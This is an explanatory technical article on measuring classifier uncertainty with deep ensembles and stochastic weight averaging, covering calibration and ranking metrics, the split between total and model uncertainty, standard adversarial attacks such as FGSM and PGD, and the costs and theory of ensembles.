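# Deep ensembles and stochastic weight averaging as measures of uncertainty, and how they behave under adversarial inputs

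## What makes a network's confidence informative, and what is an adversarial input?

A neural network that classifies images, files or sentences attaches a probability to each answer. Its users often rely on this probability to decide whether to act on the answer or pass the case to a human. Deep ensembles and stochastic weight averaging are two ways of making the probability more trustworthy. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that one network passes through late in training. Its extension, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to those weights, draws many networks from it and averages their predictions. The individual networks in a deep ensemble or drawn from SWAG are called members, and disagreement among them is a further sign of uncertainty.

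Whether that uncertainty is useful depends on who or what changed the input. Fog on a camera lens isn't meant to fool the network, but a person who alters an image to do so may be able to make it give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes one score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

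The results are positive and sum to one. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. Doubling both scores raises it to 0.98 without changing the answer. Confidence therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on which class leads.

Training gives a reason to read a network's top probability as its chance of being right. It usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true class. In expectation, this loss is lowest only when the network gives every class its true probability. But real networks have finite training data and enough capacity to fit nearly all of it. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more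 confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the two matched closely in a much older 5-layer design. Late in the training of another 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% even as the test NLL got worse.

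Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions with that confidence are right. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. A bin that holds 5% of the predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, adds 0.005. The result depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) list in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

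Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence with little computation. It rescales all scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, which changes the confidence without changing the accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Gillis and Trappenberg consider such corrections a strong baseline on data that resemble the training data, but unreliable once the data shift.

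### Right numbers and right order

A calibrated network's confidence can still be useless for finding its mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are each right 80% of the time. One assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which fifth of the answers are wrong. The other assigns 0.99 to its right answers and 0.97 to its wrong ones. Its ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.186, which is poor, but rejecting answers with confidence below 0.98 removes every error.

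The second property is ranking, or whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Confidence scores need not be probabilities to do this. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, define a confidence score as any function that ranks inputs, and an ideal one as a function that ranks them by their chance of error. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

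NLL also serves as a test score, alongside the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best in expectation by stating the true probabilities. They punish confident mistakes differently. With two classes, a wrong answer at confidence 0.6 costs 0.92 in NLL and 0.72 in Brier score. At confidence 0.99 the costs are 4.61 and 1.96. The Brier score can never exceed 2, whereas NLL has no ceiling, so a few confident errors can dominate its average.

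In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize both scores for mixing ranking with calibration. A method can therefore improve its NLL without making its errors any easier to pick out, so an ensemble's lower NLL is weak evidence that its confidence would reveal an attack.

### Two kinds of doubt

Several members give more to work with than one. The standard tool is entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally likely classes give 0.693 nats. Write p̄ for the average of the predictions p₁ to p_M of M members. Then

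H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual members' predictions. The last term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much we would expect the true label to tell us about which member to believe. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) calls this term model uncertainty, while much of the literature calls it epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the average prediction.

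Take two members and two classes, with predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each member alone has an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is disagreement. Other pairs divide up quite differently:

| Member predictions | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
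| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

If both members output (0.5, 0.5), they agree that the input is ambiguous, as a badly written digit might be. Members that output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) choose different labels, but their model uncertainty is close to zero because each assigns nearly equal probabilities to the two labels. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism of the measure. They also describe the split as a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the model. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the split without logarithms, based on the Brier score, which replaces entropy with 1 − Σₖ pₖ². For the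 first pair it yields 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32.

The last row of the table shows the outcome an attacker wants. If the true class is the second, both members are wrong, nearly certain, and in agreement, so the answer looks safe by every measure in the table. Refining the formula doesn't help. Entropy is never negative, so model uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty, and an input that makes the averaged prediction confident also limits how much the members can disagree. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, drew attention to this limit while studying dropout, a method that creates members by switching off random units of one network. They also noted that attacks tend to lower entropy as a side effect, because raising the probability of one class must lower the rest. The same limit means that total uncertainty cannot be low if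 an attack leaves the members in strong disagreement. The ensemble's ability to flag an attack therefore depends on whether one altered input can lead all the members to the same wrong answer.

### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction puts an uncertainty score to work. The system answers when uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects the rest, perhaps sending them to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

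selective risk = (number of accepted errors) / (number of accepted inputs)

Lowering the permitted uncertainty should reduce both the share of inputs a network accepts and its error rate on them. In an example from Galil and El-Yaniv, a single 18-layer network is wrong on about 5% of CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. If it rejects the fifth of the images it is least confident about, its error rate on the rest is about 0.5%.

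The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For example, if one of five predictions is wrong, accuracy is 80% regardless of how confident the network is in each. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the selective risks at one to five accepted inputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.04. If it has the highest confidence, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.457. A random order would give an AURC of 0.2 on average, which is the error rate, so an AURC above the error rate means that the confidence ranks predictions worse than a random order would on average.

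Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, express the same idea in closed form. AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error weighted by −log(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of the misclassified input. The weights average one across all inputs. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has a weight of 0.105, while one at the 99th has a weight of 4.6, more than forty times as much.

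Traub and colleagues regard that steepness as a flaw. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. In the example of five, the misplaced error then raises the average from 0.04 to 0.2, a factor of 5, compared with 11 for AURC. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the ranking of competing confidence scores on five of their six datasets. AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is easier to defend in work on attacks, where such errors are the harm in question, but it also lets a handful of inputs change the result a great deal.

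AURC rewards accuracy as well as ranking, so an ensemble may score better simply because it makes fewer mistakes. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues leave ensembles out of their experiments, citing work that attributes the benefit of ensembles more to better predictions than to better uncertainty estimates. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation of AURC treats inputs with equal confidence as if they had an order. This adds noise when many scores are exactly 0 or 1, which strong attacks can cause.

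On clean data, with no adversarial inputs, it matters little which measure of uncertainty an ensemble uses to decide which predictions to accept. Schweighofer and colleagues tested deep ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets and averaged the accuracy of the accepted predictions as the share accepted ranged from 50% to 100%. The average was 90.2% when predictions were ranked by total uncertainty, 90.1% when ranked by model uncertainty, and 83.0% when ordered at random.

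### Altering an input on purpose

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, within a stated limit, to make a model fail. The limit is part of the definition, because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The commonest choice for images caps the change to every pixel value at some ε. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which people can barely see. Within the limit, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss on the true label y as large as possible:

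maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where θ stands for the network's weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible attack, because each pixel has its own limit of ε and moving it the full distance would raise the loss as much as possible.

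Small changes to many inputs can shift a classifier's output a lot because their effects add up. In a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR image, and weights all of size 0.1, moving each input by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 3.07, enough to take a probability from 0.5 to 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.06. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with full access to a single network used FGSM with ε = 0.25. The network got 89.4% of the resulting inputs wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%, even though the attack aimed only to change the label.

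Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Each round recomputes the gradient at the current image and takes a smaller step α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has changed by more than the limit back within it. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This is evidence about typical cases, and rare inputs with much higher loss could still exist.

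An uncertainty score can move in opposite directions under one-step and many-step attacks. Schweighofer and colleagues attacked the label predicted by one network in a deep ensemble, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and compared the successful attacks with the clean originals. FGSM, which takes one step, raised the entropy of both the attacked network and the ensemble average. PGD, which takes many, lowered the attacked network's entropy below its clean level, while the average's entropy rose slightly. A detector that used only the attacked network's entropy would have done worse than chance against PGD. The slight rise in the average is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack did not target the average, and an attack that does takes some care to compute.

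### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or must build adversarial inputs on a substitute model and hope that they transfer (also fool the target). White-box attacks are considerably stronger. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones. A defence tested only on transferred inputs will therefore look better than it is. An adaptive attack goes beyond ordinary white-box access because the attacker designs it around the particular defence, including any uncertainty threshold.

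FGSM and PGD usually aim to change the predicted label, but Galil and El-Yaniv showed that an attacker can also lower the network's confidence in correct predictions and raise it in incorrect ones without changing any predicted label. In the five-prediction example, such an attack raises the AURC from 0.04 to 0.457 while accuracy stays at 80%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal it.

Natural shift is any change to the inputs that nobody chose in order to fool the model, such as blur, noise or unfamiliar objects. CIFAR-10-C, a common benchmark, applies 15 main types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. A model that handles natural shift well may still fail under attack. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise, adding or subtracting the full ε at each pixel, and it still got 86.2% of FGSM inputs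 wrong. Training on FGSM inputs cut the error to 17.9%, although the remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds, alters or relabels training examples, or interferes with training in some other way, so that the trained weights contain the fault. Inputs after deployment may then be completely ordinary, so limiting changes to them offers no protection. Ensemble members trained on the same poisoned data can all learn the same error and agree on it.

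## How is a deep ensemble built and trained?

Members of a deep ensemble share a design and a loss, and usually train on the same data. They differ only because training is partly random. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using deep ensembles to measure uncertainty, as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over the weights and were often slower and harder to train.

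### The recipe

For a classifier, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as NLL or the Brier score, as the training loss, so that training rewards accurate probabilities as well as right labels.
2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the full training set, shuffling the examples differently for each.
4. For a new input x, average the predicted probabilities with equal weights:

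p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

where θₘ stands for the weights of member m.

If five members assign the true class probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the ensemble assigns it their average, 0.75, which the one low prediction has reduced considerably. The NLL of this averaged prediction is 0.29, while the members' separate losses average 0.42. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the ensemble's NLL can never exceed the average NLL of its members. It can still be higher than that of the best member, which is 0.05 here.

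The recommended default is five networks. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. NLL fell from 0.96 with one network to 0.81 with five and 0.79 with ten. On both measures, five networks gave almost nine tenths of the improvement that ten gave. Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe five as the common choice.

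Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, found that training the networks separately gave a more accurate ensemble than training them together to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction, even though that is the prediction people will use. On CIFAR-10, four networks trained separately reached 80.7% accuracy as an ensemble, while four trained jointly reached 77.1%, the same as a single network. On ImageNet, joint training of five networks gave 49.8%, well below the 56.8% of one network alone. Lee and colleagues attributed the poor results to a lack of diversity among the jointly trained members.

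### Why every network gets all the data

Ensembles of decision trees often rely on the bootstrap, also called bagging. Each tree trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the N available, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

Bagging trains each member on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement, so a sample of 50,000 images from a training set of that size holds only about 31,600 different ones. The loss is worthwhile for decision trees when their training procedure has little randomness and would otherwise produce nearly identical trees. Neural networks already differ because they start from different weights, and they usually benefit from more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

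Lee and colleagues had measured the effect on accuracy a year earlier. In their bootstrap-only ensembles, all members had the same starting weights. The percentages below are accuracies of the averaged prediction, except in the column for one network:

| Data and network | One network | Random starts | Bootstrap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 members | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
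| CIFAR-100, 4 members | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet, 5 members | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network, 5 members | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

The fairest comparison is between random starts alone and random starts with the bootstrap, because only the data differ. Adding the bootstrap lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that missing examples caused the drop, not duplicates.

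That explains why resampling hurts, but it doesn't show that resampling would help if no data were lost. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples but found no benefit over simpler baselines. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) still recommends random starts and shuffling over bagging for deep ensembles.

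### Predicting a number

In regression the target is a number, such as a price or a temperature, and an ordinary network outputs one value with no indication of its likely error. In the deep ensemble recipe, each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). A smooth function keeps the variance positive. Training treats the target y as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and minimises its negative log-likelihood:

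loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

As the variance grows, one term rises and the other falls. If a prediction is off by 2, the loss (leaving out the constant) is 2.00 for a predicted variance of 1 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. It is lowest, at 1.19, when the variance is 4, the square of the error. The network therefore learns to predict a larger variance where its errors tend to be larger.

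The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of M normal distributions, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues simplify to one normal distribution with the same mean and variance:

μ\* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

If three members predict means of 10, 12 and 14 with variances of 1, 2 and 3, the combined mean is 12 and the combined variance is (101 + 146 + 199)/3 − 144 = 4.67. The average of the members' own variances contributes 2, and the variance of their means contributes the other 2.67. As in the split for entropy, one part is model uncertainty, which here is the variance of the means.

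In 2016, a common shortcut was to train ordinary one-output networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. In the example, this would leave out the 2. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the shortcut with five networks predicting the release year of songs, and the intervals that should have held 80% of the true values held only 20%. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the shortcut had an NLL of 17.3. One two-output network scored 2.55 and an ensemble of five scored 2.41, so most of the gain came from learning the variance. On some datasets, the two-output ensemble's average prediction was slightly less accurate, because its loss doesn't minimise squared error alone.

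### The adversarial step that most users leave out

The original algorithm included an optional step during training. Each member uses its own gradient to make an FGSM version of each training input, then minimises the sum of its losses on the original and altered inputs, both with the original label. The recommended perturbation size, ε, is 1% of each input's range. For pixels from 0 to 255, that is 2.55, about a third of the 8 that attackers are commonly allowed.

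Adversarial training was meant to smooth the predictions, so that inputs close to a training example would get similar probabilities. Smoothing in every direction would take far too much computation, and a random direction might not raise the loss. FGSM uses a direction that is likely to raise it.

The gains varied by task. On MNIST digits, the step improved accuracy, NLL and Brier score for every ensemble size the researchers tried, and it beat random changes of the same kind. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. In regression it gave no significant improvement. They didn't try it on ImageNet because of the computation required. They concluded that the step is not strictly necessary.

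Most later users of deep ensembles have dropped the adversarial training step. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the method without it, as does *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024). Comparing results on attacked inputs therefore requires checking which version each study used. The 2016 experiments don't show whether the step protects an ensemble against attacks, because they tested only ordinary inputs and unfamiliar classes. Robust training, as people now use the term, relies on larger input changes and stronger attacks than this step does.

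### Where disagreement comes from

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, and a large network has many regions of weight settings where the loss is low. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan with the 2019 explanation that ensembles do well because networks that start from different random weights settle in different low-loss regions, or basins, with high loss between them. Networks in different basins can fit the training data about equally well and still give different answers on other inputs.

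The members of a deep ensemble have to compute different functions, and distance between their weights doesn't guarantee this. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes a network's weights without changing any of its predictions. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) stresses that predictions usually vary little within a basin and much more between basins. Retraining from a new initialization is therefore more informative than taking another set of weights near the end of the same run.

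Ensemble members disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on MNIST digits and tested it on letters, the entropy of its predictions rose as they added members. But the members agreed strongly on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. So an ensemble can give an image a confident, unanimous label because it resembles a known class, even when its true class isn't among the options.

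Model uncertainty can also shrink as the members get larger. Kirsch (2024) reported this collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* and suggested that a large network may already act as an ensemble of smaller ones. Each member's prediction would then be an average, which varies less than the individual predictions behind it. If each member were the mean of 100 independent predictions, the variance between members would be a hundredth of the variance between those predictions. If this explanation is right, agreement among large networks is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than the same agreement among small ones.

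### Is it Bayesian?

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses the data D to turn it into a posterior. Predictions average over every possible network, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and represents uncertainty about which one. An ensemble combines models, which can help when none of them is true.

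Wilson and Izmailov reject the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging. If enough data left only one good solution, every member would converge on it and the ensemble would collapse to a single model, just as the Bayesian average does. No method can compute the Bayesian integral exactly for a deep network, so they think methods should be judged by how closely they approximate it. With only ten to a hundred networks, an efficient approximation would pick good solutions from many basins, which is roughly what retraining does.

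Wilson and Izmailov base their case on comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference for the true posterior. On a small regression problem, each new ensemble member brought the prediction noticeably closer to the reference. Drawing more samples from a standard variational approximation, which fits a simple distribution around one solution, barely helped. Deep ensembles also matched the reference much better than the variational method did on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. These results support calling ensembles a good approximation, but not an exact one. Even with unlimited members, each basin is weighted by how often training ends there, which need not match its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles don't converge to the posterior, but reply that most methods called Bayesian don't either.

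A more formal treatment came from Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. They consider distributions Q over weights and minimise

∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ · D(Q, P)

where ℓ is the training loss and D penalises distance from a reference distribution P. With NLL as the loss, Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty and λ = 1, the solution is the Bayesian posterior. Without the penalty, the problem has no unique answer. If two networks have equally low loss, a 50:50 mixture of them is as good as a 90:10 mixture or either one alone. Standard deep ensembles lack the kind of penalty that would single out one distribution.

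Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior learned from the data. For example, the prior could put probability 1/5 on each of five trained networks and none on any other. If all five fit the training data equally well, the data favor none of them, so the posterior equals the prior and the Bayesian prediction is the ensemble average. The proof requires every member to reach the maximum possible likelihood.

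The result is correct under its assumptions, but it gives little reason to trust the spread of the networks' predictions. The theorem also holds for a prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network, and such a prior yields no model uncertainty. The theorem therefore can't explain why five different networks are better than five copies of one.

Using Bayesian neural networks as the members does not reliably improve an ensemble. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks across several datasets, designs and approximation methods. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on data like the training data.

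### What the spread estimates

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, approach the question from frequentist statistics, which asks how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure. A repetition could change two things, the training data and the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of examples. They estimate total model uncertainty by retraining on reweighted versions of the data, and split it accordingly:

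I(bootstrap) = I(resampling) + I(seeds)

I(seeds) is the average disagreement among networks trained on the same dataset with different seeds. I(resampling) is the disagreement that remains between datasets after averaging over seeds. The networks in a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so the ensemble can measure only I(seeds).

To compare the parts, Jain and Bates trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, 900 images of skin lesions, and news articles. The CIFAR-10 test required 110 networks, with ten trained on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. They weighted the examples randomly instead of bootstrapping, which would have left some examples out. Across the four tasks, the resampling part was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the size of the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble gave 83% to 94% of the seed part and ranked inputs by uncertainty in much the same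 order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. These ratios imply that the ensemble's spread was roughly 54% of the full estimate for skin lesions and 78% for CIFAR-10.

Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian one as data accumulate, and they use this to explain why ensembles work. The proof assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that training finds the best fit. But if training always found a unique best fit, the seed would make no difference and the members of a deep ensemble would all make the same predictions. The theorem therefore supports measuring the variation that comes from resampling the data, whereas a deep ensemble measures the variation that comes from the seed. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they cover only ordinary test data.

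The error that an ensemble's disagreement misses is easier to see in regression. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) models each member's error as the sum of a part that all members share, because they trained on the same finite dataset, and a part specific to each training run. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the run-specific part to a fifth, but it doesn't reduce the shared part, which never shows up as disagreement. To estimate the missing variance, the paper proposes repeating a small part of each member's training on new data, while keeping the original ensemble for predictions.

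### What it costs

The computation and storage a deep ensemble needs grow in proportion to the number of members. Five networks need five training runs, five stored sets of weights and five forward passes for each prediction. A network with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so five take up 2 gigabytes. The training runs are independent, so an organisation with enough hardware can do them all at once. That shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The optional FGSM step roughly doubles the computation in each training step, because the network must process every altered input as well.

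Sharing weights among the members reduces the computation an ensemble needs. Lee and colleagues built networks with common early layers that branch into separate members. On ImageNet with CaffeNet, sharing the first layer gave 59.6% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for fully separate networks. Sharing all five convolutional layers reduced accuracy to 55.3%, which is lower than a single network's. They didn't measure uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show how much useful disagreement remained among the members.

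BatchEnsemble shares far more. All members use one weight matrix W, and member m multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple matrix built from two short vectors:

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights and needs only 2,000 extra numbers for each member. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, its corrupted version and SVHN, the method performed almost the same as a single network in accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, and worse than a deep ensemble. In a controlled test on MNIST, its members had nearly identical weights and predictions.

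## How does stochastic weight averaging work, and when does it give uncertainty?

SWA averages weights from a single training run, so it avoids the extra runs that a deep ensemble needs. The averaged network is often more accurate, but because it is only one network, uncertainty can't be measured by how much members' predictions differ. SWAG makes this possible by estimating how much the weights varied during the run and using that estimate to sample several networks.

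### One run, one averaged network

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of training examples and moves the weights a short way against it. The learning rate sets the length of the step, and in ordinary training it shrinks over time so that the weights settle. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, kept it fairly high near the end of training and averaged the results. Their method has five steps:

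1. Train a network as usual, for either the normal number of epochs (passes through the training data) or about three quarters of it.
2. Continue training with a learning rate that stays constant, or one that falls steadily over a few epochs and then jumps back up.
3. Record the weights after every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the end of each cycle, when the rate is lowest.
4. Add each recorded set of weights w to a running average.
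5. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for the averaged weights.

If the average already contains n sets of weights, the update is

w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

Stochastic weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights, so training needs only one extra copy of them. For example, if a weight takes the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 in turn, its running average is 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0.

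The last step applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and standard deviation. Training never runs the network with the averaged weights, so these statistics have to be computed afterwards, in one more pass through the training data with the averaged weights held fixed.

Averaging the steps of SGD is an idea from the 1980s. Before SWA, people who applied it to neural networks usually combined a moving average with a shrinking learning rate, which Izmailov and colleagues found to perform about as well as ordinary training. SWA gave higher accuracy (in percent, averaged over three runs):

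| Data and network | Ordinary training | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 50% more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

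With equal training, the gain was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA added 0.6 to 0.8 points to three networks that had already finished training, but this was not compared with ten more epochs of ordinary training.

SWA's gains depend on choices made by hand. *Parameter Averaging in Link Prediction* (2025) describes SWA as highly sensitive to the epoch when averaging begins, because starting early includes poorly trained weights and starting late brings little benefit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *SeWA* and propose learning which recorded weights to include in the average.

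### Why the average does better

With a high learning rate, the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions without reaching its centre. Suppose a network has a million weights and each fluctuates independently around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical recorded network is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 units from the centre, and almost none is much closer. The average of 25 independent recordings is about 2 units away. Real recordings from one run are not independent, so the improvement is smaller, but it can still be large. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate. The individual networks were about 65% accurate, and their average was 81.7% accurate.

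Izmailov and colleagues also argued that the centre is better because it is flat, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights move. Training loss and test error vary with the weights in similar ways, but their shapes are slightly shifted from each other. Imagine a valley whose flat floor runs from −1 to 1 on the training data and from −0.8 to 1.2 on the test data. A solution at −0.95 is on the floor in training but on the wall in testing, whereas a solution at 0 is on the floor in both. To test this, they moved the weights away from the SWA solution and from the ordinary training solution in ten random directions, and along the line between the two. The loss rose more slowly around the SWA solution. Ordinary training had ended near the edge of a wide flat region, with slightly lower training loss but higher test error than SWA.

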